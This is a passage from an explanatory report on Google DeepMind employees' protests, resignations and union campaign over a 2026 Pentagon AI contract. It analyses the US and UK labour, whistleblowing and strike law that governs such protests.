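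Google managers also reassured staff that the Pentagon would get only API access to Google's commercial models, on industry-standard terms. An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the amended contract included such access.

Turner called this misleading. Employees who hear "API access" tend to imagine requests passing through Google's own systems, where the company could check them. He guessed that Google would instead install servers inside a closed military network, so the military would have API access but Google would see none of the requests. His guess fits what is publicly known about such networks. The reassurance does mean that Google was not building a special model for weapons, but it does not address the employees' fear that the military could use the ordinary model for targeting or surveillance.

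### How the Pentagon reduced its dependence on any one supplier

On 1 May, four days after Google signed, the Pentagon announced its agreements with eight companies for AI on classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, SpaceX and the start-up Reflection. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had renegotiated OpenAI's contract, said the department would "never again" rely on a single AI provider. He called the agreements a "counterstatement" to the dispute with Anthropic.

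With so many suppliers, the Pentagon can more easily replace any one company or punish one that refuses. When it banned Claude, it had to allow six months to phase the model out. With eight suppliers already under contract, it could drop one with much less disruption. Switching may be harder than officials hope, because models differ in quality and Nvidia and Oracle are not known mainly for their models. But employees at any one company can no longer assume that the Pentagon needs their employer.

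Turner accepts much of this, including that the Pentagon would have rejected his proposal and that xAI would have supplied its models anyway. But he argues that Google could still have walked away, and that it might have formed a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic if it had shown independence earlier. Such a coalition was possible in February, before OpenAI signed, but by late April only Anthropic was left to join.

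### The resignations

Turner left Google DeepMind on 9 June without another job. On his last day he pointed out to colleagues that Hassabis had announced in 2025 that Google was removing its ban on weapons and surveillance, and had later told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles". Hassabis had explained that the fundamental principle was always to weigh benefits against harms, but Turner considers the claim that nothing had changed incompatible with the ban's removal.

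Turner and Hassabis also disagree about whether to leave or stay. Hassabis told his biographer that a seat at the table lets him help decide safety questions when they arise. Turner asks what that seat produced, given that the contract contained no binding concession to employees who had raised ethical concerns. He admits that Hassabis may have prevented something worse. Outsiders cannot settle this, because private influence leaves little trace whether or not it works.

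René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on the security of Google's Android phone software, resigned that same month. In an internal message announcing the decision, Mayrhofer desperately hoped that Google's leaders would rediscover their moral compass and accused them of abandoning earlier principles on ethics and sustainability, according to *Google-chef lämnar i protest* (Stenlund, 2026). The military contracts were therefore not the only grievance, though Collins presents them as the main one. Mayrhofer was senior enough to make international news but was not one of the people Gemini depended on.

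When he wrote his essay, Turner knew of nobody else who had left over the deal. More followed in October. Nolan reported that Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind research scientist, had publicly called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words". Kirsch resigned early that month and told the BBC that Google's governance was not good enough for it to deploy AI safely in military and classified settings. Sofia Liguori, the research engineer, left a few weeks later, and the BBC spoke to others who had left or were preparing to leave. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026) relays the BBC's interviews in Chinese.

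Google told the BBC that it follows a consistent process for reviewing public-sector contracts, including compliance with its AI Principles. It did not change the agreement. By then, four people had resigned publicly in a little over four months, compared with about a dozen in one month in 2018. The slower pace made each departure easier for Google to handle.

### The August departures

On 5 August Jeff Dean left Google after 27 years. *Google DeepMind shakeup* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he left with three other prominent engineers, Oriol Vinyals, Quoc Le and Sanjay Ghemawat, to found a start-up called Discovery Loop. Dean and Vinyals had led Gemini together. Hassabis gave up running DeepMind the same day.

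There is little evidence that this was the revolt of senior researchers Turner had hoped for. According to *Google's Jeff Dean* (Herzlich, 2026), Pichai said Dean was leaving on good terms, and Alphabet agreed to invest in the start-up and supply it with computing power. A company would be unlikely to do that for someone who had quit in protest. Turner praised Dean for leaving but left the reason open, writing "whether or not his departure was due to the Pentagon deal".

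DeepMind had many other problems. It had repeatedly delayed the release of its Gemini 3.5 Pro model and had fallen behind rivals in AI that writes code. In one week in June it lost Noam Shazeer, another leader of Gemini, to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Employees told Nolan that people were leaving because rivals offered more money, because they were frustrated at being behind, and because they hoped to get rich from shares in companies about to go public. They also described burnout from 60-hour weeks. Anger over defence work added to these tensions, but nobody has shown that it caused Dean's departure or the reorganisation.

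The departures are a rough test of Turner's theory about hard-to-replace people. He had predicted that losing Dean would be a disaster for Google, but Pichai named Koray Kavukcuoglu to lead work on the next model, Gemini 4, on the day the departure became public. Dean left on friendly terms, however, so Google could plan for his exit, and it kept a financial stake in what he did next. The damage would have been much greater if he had resigned suddenly in April, publicly explained why, and been followed by several colleagues. Alphabet was also willing to fund the start-up, which suggests that it valued these people highly, so Turner was probably right that they had more leverage than a large group of ordinary engineers.

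### Why Google did not back down this time

The biggest difference from 2018 was that Google risked more by refusing. Maven was a $15 million contract, and the Pentagon did not punish Google for leaving it. In 2026 Google had a large government business to protect and had just watched the administration try to cut Anthropic off from the whole defence industry. Google also faced antitrust cases handled by the same administration's Justice Department. Turner thought this would push Google towards signing, although no document shows that executives made the connection.

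The form of the deal also favoured management. In 2018 Google could satisfy its staff by letting a contract expire on a set date, and employees had about three months between the first news reports and the company's decision. The 2026 agreement amended an existing contract, and staff had no announced deadline to organise around. Google could not safely wait either, because Hegseth's order required "any lawful use" terms in all Pentagon AI contracts by early July. Google had also been expanding its military work in small steps. In March it supplied Gemini agents, which can carry out tasks for a user, to the Pentagon's workforce of three million on unclassified systems, according to The Next Web. After that, classified work looked less like a new direction than Maven had.

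Employees were also in a weaker bargaining position. Layoffs had made many of them more cautious, Google had closed forums where staff once organised, and they could no longer cite a written ban on weapons. These changes help explain the smaller number of signatures, but they probably did not decide the outcome. A petition as large as the one against Project Maven might have embarrassed Google without outweighing the threat of a government penalty.

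Google also avoided the public anger that had helped OpenAI's staff. Nolan found that Google's deal received less scrutiny than OpenAI's, even inside Google, although legal experts thought its terms were more permissive. OpenAI had signed within hours of the government's ban on Anthropic, and many customers saw it as taking advantage of a rival's punishment. By the time Google signed, "any lawful use" agreements were no longer new, and the DeepMind researcher told Nolan that some colleagues had not heard of the letter opposing such an agreement.

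## How employers limit protest and what the law protects

Employers can weaken a protest through measures such as dismissing its leaders or binding staff to silence. The law restrains them less than many employees probably assume. It mainly protects complaints about working conditions or lawbreaking, so it often doesn't cover objections to selling AI to an armed force.

### Dismissals at Google and Microsoft

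On 16 April 2024, Google employees held sit-ins at offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, against Project Nimbus, the company's cloud contract with Israel. Google fired 28 people the next day and about 50 in all. It said they had disrupted work and made colleagues feel unsafe. It later said it had confirmed that everyone it fired took part in disruptive activity inside its buildings.

The workers answered that their protest was peaceful and concerned their working conditions, according to Claims Journal. No Tech for Apartheid, the campaign behind the sit-ins, said Google also dismissed people who did not directly take part. The two sides may have disagreed about who counted as a participant, for example if some colleagues only stood nearby in support. If Google did dismiss bystanders, it also deterred people who would never occupy an office.

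Microsoft dismissed protesters several times in 2025. In April it dismissed Ibtihal Aboussad, the AI engineer who had interrupted an anniversary event, and told her she could have raised her concerns with a manager. In May it dismissed Joe Lopez, who had interrupted Satya Nadella's speech. Datamation's *Microsoft Blocks Israeli Military Access to AI and Cloud* (2025) reports that Microsoft dismissed four more employees after the August protests, which included the sit-in in Brad Smith's office. The company said the four had seriously breached its policies and that the protests had created safety concerns.

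The Microsoft protesters replied that they had tried petitions and staff meetings first and leaders had dodged their questions. Nearly every employee Alvarez interviewed about the protests had lost their job, though none regretted it. Some had also risked their immigration status, because a US work visa usually depends on having an employer.

Dismissal weakens open protest and refusal of work because it removes experienced organisers and shows other employees what they could lose. It can also backfire by attracting publicity. Datamation wrote that the August dismissals "only sharpened the spotlight" on Microsoft.

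Both companies can reasonably object to people occupying offices. Colleagues need to be able to work, and an employer that tolerated a sit-in for one cause would struggle to forbid it for another. Neither company is known to have dismissed anyone just for signing a petition against a military contract. Petitions were safer for employees but easier for the companies to ignore, and on their own they had achieved little at either company since 2018.

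### Control of forums, email and news

Employees have to find sympathetic colleagues before they can organise a petition or joint refusal, so closing an internal forum weakens both. Google closed one after Project Maven, and by 2026 Alex Turner was contacting possible petitioners privately.

Employers also limit protest, on a smaller scale, by moderating what employees post. When Google deleted links that Sofia Liguori had posted about Nimbus, it cited a policy against "aggressive language", according to Breese. Such policies have an ordinary purpose, since arguments about Gaza can make a workplace miserable for people on every side. But a moderator who removes posts containing the word "genocide" also removes some employees' main objection to the contract.

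In May 2025, Microsoft blocked emails containing words such as "Gaza". It said protesters had sent unsolicited political messages to tens of thousands of colleagues, and that staff who wanted to discuss politics had a separate forum. Most employers would dislike such mass emails. The forum was a poor substitute for mass email, though, because it reached only people who had chosen to join it.

US law gives employees little help here. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that handles disputes over workplace rights, ruled in 2019 that employers may generally bar staff from using company email to organise, as long as the ban does not single out organising. Google did settle a charge over coercive workplace rules in March 2025, according to the NLRB's *Google* (2024), but the public record does not identify the rules.

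An employer can also keep a deal secret until it has signed, which leaves employees dependent on leaks for any warning. Press reports let hundreds of Google staff petition against the classified agreement of April 2026, but their letter went to Sundar Pichai only on the day the company signed. However, staff who learn about contracts from reporters have more reason to talk to reporters themselves, so secrecy may move the argument from the company's internal forums to the press.

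### The cost of leaving

Retention bonuses and shares that employees receive only if they stay make resigning expensive. Some DeepMind staff also have non-compete clauses, which bar them from working for a rival after they leave. Former employees said these clauses last up to 12 months and Google usually keeps paying people during that time, according to HR Grapevine (2025). Google says it uses the clauses selectively to protect sensitive work, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules*. California does not enforce non-competes, but UK courts can enforce one that is no wider than the employer reasonably needs.

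These measures make a threat to resign less believable. They do not much reduce the harm to Google when someone does resign, because it still loses the person's work and may also have to pay them for a year. A non-compete mainly deters researchers who want to move to a rival with stricter limits on military use, such as Anthropic, and is less of a deterrent to those who want to leave AI altogether.

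### Sofia Liguori and the lifelong clause

According to Biddle, Liguori stopped working the day after Google's Pentagon agreement became public in April 2026, using sick leave and holiday. She resigned in October and published her employment contract, which barred her for life from criticising the company. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) recounts that she told the BBC she had decided to ignore the restriction. She told Breese that she had always been prepared for Google to dismiss her, but that "being sued by Google is different".

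A non-disparagement clause limits what people can say about a company after they resign. The company loses an employee either way, but a researcher who explains why they left can also hurt its reputation and recruitment. The clause can also discourage leaks, even when it has no legal force over them, because few people want to pay a lawyer to check whether it does.

Liguori's case led other UK staff to check their own contracts, and some found the same clause. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that dozens joined an internal discussion about it, in which some mentioned George Orwell's *1984*. On 3 November, The Washington Post reported the dispute and two concessions by Google. An executive had told UK staff that the company does not enforce the clause against former employees, and a spokesperson said Google had recently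 changed new employees' contracts so that the ban ends when they leave.

Existing contracts had not changed by 5 November, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). On 1 December Steinhorn reported that Google was "looking to" amend them, but Google has not announced any amendments.

Google says in a statement quoted by The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* that it has always encouraged "an open dialogue about safety and responsibility". It also has internal channels for raising concerns. Employees still want the clause removed. One told the Post that if Google cannot enforce it, the only reason to keep it is "to basically intimidate people".

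The employees have the better argument. Google's assurance has some legal value, because English courts can hold a company to a promise that someone has relied on. But a former employee would have to argue this in court against one of the world's richest companies, and the assurance doesn't help current employees. Google could also easily remove the clause. In 2024, after Vox reported that OpenAI's departing staff risked losing their shares unless they agreed never to criticise the company, OpenAI released most former employees from those terms.

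### When US labour law protects a protest

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. An employee who objects alone, purely on their own behalf, usually falls outside it. Managers also fall outside it, so many of the directors and vice presidents who signed the April 2026 letter to Sundar Pichai probably had no protection.

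A protest about a customer is a borderline case. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court held that employees may campaign on issues beyond their workplace, but that at some point the connection to their interests as employees becomes too weak. The connection is fairly strong when engineers complain that their employer assigned them to work on targeting software without telling them. It is weaker when they say that Google should not sell to Israel, because they are objecting to the company's business rather than their own jobs.

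Legal protection also depends on the form of the protest. The Supreme Court ruled in 1939 that employers could dismiss workers who had occupied a factory, and in 1953 that they could dismiss workers who attacked the company's product without linking the attack to a labour dispute. The Nimbus protesters therefore had to show both that the contract affected their working conditions and that a sit-in was an acceptable way to object to it.

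The labour board nearly tested the first issue in a case involving Google's work for US Customs and Border Protection. In late 2019 Google dismissed several employees who had protested against this work and other company practices, such as hiring an anti-union consultancy (Brightmine, *NLRB Files Complaint Against Google for Illegally Spying On, Firing Employees*, 2020). Google said they had broken its data security rules. The board's prosecutors eventually accused the company of illegally dismissing five people, and argued that the law protected protest against the border contract itself (Fortune, 2021).

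No judge ruled on that argument. One of the five, Laurence Berland, settled in 2021. The others settled in March 2022, after a judge ordered Google to hand over more than 1,500 documents it considered confidential, according to Masmoudi (2022). Some of the evidence concerned Project Vivian, which Dave and Love describe as Google's effort to quell worker activism. Google denied wrongdoing, and the settlement terms are secret. Kathryn Spiers, one of the dismissed engineers, concluded that there is "no real recourse" and that Google could dismiss anyone if it was willing to fight in court.

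The Nimbus complaint has not produced a ruling either. The dismissed workers accused Google of retaliation and asked for their jobs back. NLRB's *Google, LLC* (2024) lists a charge that matches their complaint, filed on 29 April 2024, as open, with no decision recorded. Even if the workers won, it would cost Google little, because the board can order a company to rehire people and pay their lost wages but cannot fine the company.

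Employees of SpaceX may have even less protection. The company owns the AI developer xAI and is one of the eight suppliers to the Pentagon's classified networks. In February 2026 the labour board dropped a case about SpaceX engineers fired after taking part in a letter criticising chief executive Elon Musk. The board said SpaceX belonged under the agency that oversees railways and airlines, according to Fox Business' *NLRB dismisses SpaceX case over fired engineers, signals no future enforcement action*. The law covering those industries lacks equivalent protections, according to Insurance Journal's *Labor Board Gives Up Oversight of Musk's SpaceX* (2026). It is unclear whether that law would also cover staff who work only on xAI's models.

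UK law makes a similar distinction for strikes. Unions can lawfully organise a strike only after a ballot, and only if the dispute is mainly about matters such as pay, conditions or job duties. A strike over whether DeepMind staff must work on weapons might qualify, but one over whether Google should have military customers at all probably would not.

### What whistleblowing law covers

The UK's Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who disclose certain kinds of wrongdoing, including after they have left the job. The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a danger to someone's health or safety, or one of a few other kinds of wrongdoing. The wrongdoing can take place in any country. A contract cannot override this protection, so the DeepMind clause is void whenever it would block a protected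 disclosure.

The whistleblowing Act may cover much of what protesters want to say. An employee who presents evidence that Google is helping an army break the laws of war could be making a protected disclosure, while one who says only that Google should be ashamed of the contract is expressing an opinion. For an employee who opposes a lawful military use, the most promising ground is danger to health or safety, because it does not require anyone to have broken the law. But a tribunal might hesitate to apply it to lawful killing in war. The Act also sets stricter conditions for going to the press than for telling the employer.

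California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects whistleblowers at companies that develop the most advanced AI models, but it is poorly suited to disputes over military contracts. It covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which excludes most engineers. Those employees may report either a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from "catastrophic risk", which means roughly a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage. The law also limits this to listed types of incident, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or killing people without meaningful human oversight.

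SB 53 excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, so a lawful Pentagon use of AI does not count, however many people it kills. The exclusion does not cover foreign armed forces, but an employee worried about the Israeli military's use of AI would still have to show a risk of the type and size the law specifies. Employees could more easily use SB 53 if their employer misled the public about its safety framework.

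### An engineer who discovers a targeting project

Suppose an engineer in California has a security clearance and learns that their company's model runs on a classified network and ranks targets for airstrikes. An officer reviews each target, and the project appears lawful. The table compares the engineer's position in this case with their position if the project broke the law, for example by skipping a legally required review.

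| What the engineer does | If the project is lawful | If it breaks the law |
|---|---|---|
| Objects alone to a manager | Little protection | State law protects a report to a manager who can investigate |
| Objects together with cleared colleagues | Federal labour law may protect them if the complaint is about their own work | State whistleblowing law may also protect them |
| Refuses the task | The company can usually dismiss them | State law protects refusal to take part in a violation |
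| Reports it to the Pentagon's inspector general or Congress | Federal law protects reports of serious problems such as gross waste or danger to public safety | Federal law protects the report |
| Gives classified details to a reporter | Risks prosecution | Risks prosecution |

The engineer's safest first step is to join colleagues in writing to management about the employees' own duties and asking for a right to transfer. Refusing the work is riskier, even as a group, because US labour law generally does not protect employees who refuse one task while still being paid for the rest of the job. If the engineer reports the project to an official, they must use a channel cleared for classified information.

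A colleague in London who has no clearance and knows only that the company plans to bid for such a project would risk breaching confidentiality by telling a reporter, but probably wouldn't risk prosecution for revealing state secrets. UK whistleblowing law might protect them if they first warned the company of a danger to civilians and went to the press only after it ignored them.

The wording of the military contract affects what both engineers can report. Under "any lawful use" terms, the military can do a great deal without breaking the contract, so an employee has less to report. UK law treats a breach of contract as a breach of a legal obligation, so the London engineer would have something definite to disclose if the military broke a binding ban on targeting. Google's agreement with the Pentagon sets no binding limit on autonomous weapons, so an employee who saw the system used for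 them might have no breach to report.

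## The union campaign at Google DeepMind

Employees have few legal rights when they protest individually against a military contract, and some at Google DeepMind are trying to gain more by unionising. In May 2026 two unions asked Google to recognise them as the representatives of DeepMind's UK staff. Google declined, and in November the unions began statutory recognition, the UK legal procedure through which a union can require an employer to bargain with it.

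A union could make employee pressure last longer. Once management has answered a petition, organisers have to start again with the next contract, but an employer must keep meeting a recognised union. If the authorities impose recognition, the employer normally cannot try to end it for three years. UK law also bars employers from dismissing someone for campaigning for recognition.

### The campaign so far

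Bot Mutiny, summarising a report by WIRED, dates the campaign to February 2025, when Google removed its pledge not to build AI for weapons. Employees quoted in The Jewish Chronicle's *Hundreds of Google DeepMind employees trying to obstruct technology deals with Israel* said that reports of Google supplying Israel's defence ministry had also caused "disquiet". Unite the Union's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* gives more conventional causes for an earlier union campaign across Google UK, including the mass layoffs of 2023, repeated reorganisations, and concerns about pay and grievance procedures.

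In spring 2026, DeepMind members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) voted by 98% to seek recognition alongside Unite, another large union. The result became public on 5 May, a week after Google signed its classified agreement with the Pentagon. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that only CWU members voted, not DeepMind's staff as a whole. The CWU has not published how many members it has there. If it had 120 members in an office of 1,200, a 98% vote would represent at most 118 people, about a tenth of the staff.

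The campaign has four main demands, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*:

- an end to the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military
- the return of the pledge on weapons and surveillance
- an independent ethics oversight body
- an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds

Google replied in a letter of 19 May, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). It declined to bargain "on pay, hours and holiday", as a spokesperson put it to Alliance News, but offered talks through Acas, the state-backed conciliation service. Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) reports that this opened a 20-working-day period for talks, which the two sides could extend.

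After the talks failed, the unions applied on 12 November to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), the public body that decides recognition disputes. John Chadfield of the CWU complained that Google had left the talks to human resources and labour relations staff, who treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", according to Bot Mutiny. Google said it had acted in good faith and had listened to employees on both sides. Some staff oppose the union, but nobody has published how many.

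In early December 2026 the application was apparently still pending, and a ballot was likely but not settled. Steinhorn wrote on 1 December that staff would vote soon, but did not mention any decision by the CAC to hold a ballot. WIRED reported only that organisers expected one in the coming months.

Reports also differ on how many people the union would represent. WIRED reported roughly 1,000 staff in "product-focused roles", while Steinhorn reported 1,200, the same number she gave for the size of the London office. The two figures may cover different groups. If the unions' application does leave out some researchers, the union would not bargain for some of the people Google would find hardest to replace.

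### How statutory recognition works

The Employment Rights Act 2025 made recognition much easier to win. The table shows the main tests before and after 6 April 2026, based on A&O Shearman's *Lowering the bar* and the CAC's notice, *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026). The "bargaining unit" is the group of workers the union would negotiate for.

| Step | Before 6 April 2026 | Rule for the DeepMind application |
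|---|---|---|
| Membership | At least 10% of the proposed unit belong to the union | Same |
| Wider support | Union shows that a majority would probably favour recognition | No such test |
| Bargaining unit | The two sides agree on it, or the CAC decides | Same, but hiring after the application can no longer enlarge it |
| Need for a ballot | Usually, unless most of the unit are already members | Same |
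| Winning the ballot | A majority of votes, including at least 40% of the whole unit | A majority of votes |

The unions therefore need about 100 to 120 members at DeepMind to pass the first test. The government can lower this threshold to as little as 2%, and a minister said in February that it would consult on doing so later in the year (Parallel Parliament's *Trade Union Recognition* (2026)). Most applications pass this stage, according to the Central Arbitration Committee's *2025/26 Annual Report* (2026).

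Staff and employers can also disagree about who belongs in the bargaining unit. For example, the Wikimedia Foundation's UK staff and their formal employer could not agree on whether to include managers, so the CAC scheduled a hearing for 29 October (Wiki Workers United, *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration*, 2026). DeepMind could face a similar dispute over team leaders or researchers.

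The change to the ballot rules could decide the result. These invented votes assume a bargaining unit of 1,200 people.

| Yes votes | No votes | Turnout | Old rules | Current rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 260 | 55% | Union loses, because it needs 480 yes votes | Union wins |
| 260 | 240 | 42% | Union loses | Union wins |
| 520 | 540 | 88% | Union loses | Union loses |

In a unit of 1,000, the 400 yes votes in the first row would have been exactly 40%, so the union would have won under the old rules too. The dispute over the number of eligible staff matters much less now. In the second row, the union wins with the support of only 22% of the unit. Google could fairly object that such a union hardly represents its staff, although opponents would have had the same chance to vote. Organisers told Steinhorn they hope more than half of the office will take part.

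Google must also give the unions access to the staff who vote on recognition. The government plans to require access meetings at least once every five working days during the recognition process, according to DLA Piper. Google has separately agreed to let a third union, Prospect, recruit at its UK offices, including King's Cross in London (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*). That agreement gives Prospect access to staff but not recognition. Recognising another union for the same staff could have blocked the CWU and Unite's application.

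Recognition cases take about 22 weeks on average, according to A&O Shearman. At that pace, a result would come in mid-April 2027. Some cases take much longer. The CWU applied for recognition at an Apple shop in Cambridge in May 2025, and the CAC ruled against it more than a year later (Central Arbitration Committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026)). A union that loses a ballot generally has to wait three years to apply again for the same group of workers.

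### What Google would have to discuss

Winning the ballot would not require Google to discuss its military contracts. Under the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992, statutory recognition covers bargaining over pay, hours and holidays, unless both sides agree to add other subjects. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind already argues that staff cannot negotiate over which contracts and technologies they work on, and it is right that the law cannot force it to bargain over them. The unions know about this limit, since Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*, from the earlier campaign, asked for bargaining on "Pay, Hours & Holidays".

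Even on these subjects, the law can require Google to negotiate but not to accept any proposal. If the two sides cannot agree on how to bargain, the CAC can impose a procedure that the courts can enforce.

Recognition also requires an employer to give the union the information it needs for bargaining, and to consult it about large-scale redundancies and transfers of staff to another business (Lewis Silkin, 2026). The union can ask for consultation on health and safety and on training. These rights are unlikely to make Google disclose what it has sold to the Pentagon, because the union does not need that information to negotiate pay, and the 1992 Act exempts disclosures that would harm national security.

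A recognised union could still use pay to get concessions on ethics. Suppose it demanded a rise of £10,000 for each of 1,000 people, at a cost of £10 million a year, and offered to accept less in return for a right to refuse military work. Google might find it cheaper to grant that right than to pay the full rise. But it could easily afford the £10 million, and members who joined for better pay might not want to accept less.

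A voluntary agreement could go much further, because the two sides can include any subject they like. Google could promise to tell the union about military deals before signing them, or give it a place in the company's ethics review. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff could regain influence if they got "a seat at the table" in the ethics review, in deployment decisions or even on Alphabet's board.

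However, UK law presumes that an agreement between a union and an employer is not legally binding unless it is in writing and says that it is binding. Terms about an individual's job can become part of their employment contract, which they can enforce in court. A right to refuse certain tasks would be well suited to this, but a promise not to sell to Israel's defence ministry would not, because it does not concern any particular person's job. To make the weapons pledge binding, the unions would probably need Google to agree expressly that they could enforce it.

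Google has little reason to agree to any of this now, and has refused to recognize the union voluntarily even to bargain over pay. It might reconsider if the union won a ballot decisively or if more researchers resigned.

### A right to refuse work

The right to refuse is the most achievable of the four demands because Google could grant it without giving up a customer. Organisers told Steinhorn that they want to be able to withdraw from work on technology that could help governments kill civilians indiscriminately or conduct surveillance.

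It is hard to decide which work a right to refuse should cover. If it covered all improvements to Gemini, an objector could refuse most of their job while still drawing a salary, which no employer would accept. But most DeepMind staff would never have a chance to use a right limited to projects for a named military customer.

British courts have dealt with a similar problem in medicine. The Abortion Act 1967 lets people with a conscientious objection refuse to participate in abortions. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled against two midwives who also objected to supervising and supporting the staff involved, because the right covered only hands-on participation. A court that took the same approach to AI might protect an engineer who declined to adapt a model to choose targets, but not one who declined to improve the underlying model's image recognition.

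Even a narrow right to refuse could sometimes matter. Google has promised to help adjust its safety filters for the Pentagon, and it might struggle to keep that promise if enough of the people with the necessary skills refused. But it could give the work to staff in California, whom a UK agreement would not cover. Like Microsoft's offer of transfers in 2018, the right would mostly let employees avoid work that violates their consciences, without stopping the sale.

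### Whether staff could strike over customers

A union does not need recognition to call a strike, but at least half of the members it wants to call out must vote in the strike ballot. If the CWU and Unite had 400 members at DeepMind and wanted to call them all out, at least 200 would have to vote, so 110 votes to 100 in favour would be enough but 190 to nil would not. The 2025 Act will abolish this turnout rule, but the government has not set a date, according to the TUC, the federation of British trade unions.

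Other strike rules have become more favourable to unions and strikers. According to the government's guidance *Trade union law*, a successful vote in a ballot opened since 18 February 2026 authorises action for 12 months instead of six. Unions must give 10 days' notice, down from 14. Employees who join a lawful strike are now protected from unfair dismissal however long it lasts, rather than for roughly the first 12 weeks. Ministers also plan to ban measures short of dismissal that are meant to punish or deter strikers, according to Morgan Lewis (2026).

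Under UK law, a lawful strike requires a "trade dispute", which must be between workers and their own employer and mainly about their employment. In 1977 the Court of Appeal held that a broadcasting union had no trade dispute when it threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup final to South Africa in protest at apartheid. A strike to make Google end its contract with the Israeli military would probably fail for the same reason. DeepMind's staff might face a further problem if their formal employer was not the Google company that held the contract.

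In the BBC case, Lord Denning suggested that if the union had asked for a contract term letting its members refuse to work on broadcasts to South Africa, and the BBC had said no, that could have been a trade dispute. Staff at DeepMind could similarly strike for a right to refuse military work. In 2003 the House of Lords accepted that a comparable dispute, over whether teachers had to teach a particular disruptive pupil, was a trade dispute.

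Lord Cross, a judge in the House of Lords, warned in 1982 that a union cannot turn an unrelated dispute into one about employment merely by demanding a new contract term. Parliament also tightened the definition of a trade dispute that year. Google would probably tell a court that the real aim was to end its military contracts, and could quote the campaign's demands as evidence. The unions would therefore have a better chance if they kept a strike over job duties clearly separate from their campaign against customers.

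DeepMind staff have also considered "research strikes", in which they would stop doing work likely to significantly improve products such as Gemini, according to Computer Weekly. This could hurt Google without anyone walking out, and managers might take weeks to notice. However, it would still be industrial action, so without a ballot and a lawful dispute, Google could discipline participants and might be entitled to withhold their pay.

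### The Alphabet Workers Union

Google employees in the US formed the Alphabet Workers Union with the Communications Workers of America in January 2021. The union has never been recognised as the bargaining representative of Google's own workforce. It chose instead to organise a minority of staff across the company and to admit contractors and temporary workers who work for Google but are employed by other firms. Membership grew from a few hundred to more than 1,000, still less than 1% of Alphabet's workforce.

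This model has some advantages for protesters. The union could start work without winning a company-wide vote, and no statute limits its campaigns to pay, hours and holidays. It can publicise a military contract, help dismissed members and file complaints with the US labour board. But Google does not have to negotiate with it, and after the launch the company said it would keep dealing with employees directly.

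The Alphabet Workers Union has had more formal success among contractors. In 2023, YouTube Music workers employed by the outsourcing company Cognizant voted 41–0 to join. Google refused to bargain with them, arguing that it was not their employer.

If DeepMind's UK staff win union recognition, they will be in a stronger position than their US colleagues to bargain over pay, but not necessarily over military sales. US law also generally lets companies decide what business to be in without bargaining over it, even when they recognise a union.

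Bot Mutiny reports that the UK organisers hope staff at OpenAI and Anthropic will copy their approach. Unions at several developers could make it easier to organise a joint refusal of the kind employees proposed in February 2026. Sympathy strikes are unlawful in the UK, so each union there would need a lawful dispute with its own employer to strike. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that American AI workers seem more worried about AI's risk to human survival than about military contracts, and thought this worry might be enough for them to start their own union movement.

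## Whether protest changes how developers judge risk

A company can give in to employee protests just to calm its staff, without changing its view of the risk. Its executives may then sign a similar contract once the anger has faded. If the protests persuade them that a use is dangerous, the effect should last longer, because they will probably refuse the next contract like it.

Protest could influence a risk judgment if expert staff point out a hazard that the assessors missed, if executives respond by ordering a review or creating a permanent review body, or if safety teams start testing models for something new. The evidence that protest has influenced ethics reviews is fairly good for 2018 and thin since then. There is no public evidence that it has changed what any developer tests its models for.

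### The reviews that followed Maven

Google built a formal review process in the months after it published its AI Principles, and Kent Walker described it in December 2018. A "responsible innovation" team made the initial assessments, senior experts from across the company advised, and a council of executives decided the hardest cases. Google had already carried out more than 100 reviews, which considered the severity and likelihood of the best and worst outcomes of each product or deal. The reviews led Google to hold off selling a general-purpose facial recognition service.

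Employees deserve some of the credit for Google's AI Principles, which the company wrote in response to the Maven protest. Google might have written something similar anyway, since Microsoft published AI principles in early 2018 without a staff protest. But the timing of Google's Principles and Diane Greene's promise to staff in April 2018 make this the best example of protest changing how a developer judges risk.

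Employees also helped to end an outside advisory council on AI ethics that Google announced in March 2019. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender rights and immigration. Google dissolved the council little more than a week after announcing it. The petitioners may have been right about the member, but the company lost an outside source of advice.

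Later reviews have mostly examined customers. Microsoft's investigations in 2025 looked at how an Israeli unit had used the company's services, but did not assess what any model could do. They led Microsoft to adopt stricter checks before it signs security contracts.

The 2026 backlash against OpenAI may have contributed to a plan for a Pentagon working group on AI. When OpenAI announced its amended contract on 2 March, it said the Pentagon would bring together leaders from AI laboratories, cloud companies and the department's own policy and operational staff. OpenAI expected the group to discuss new AI capabilities, privacy and national security. The announcement gave the group no power to block particular uses of AI and gave ordinary employees no role in it.

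### Google's exit from the drone-swarm contest

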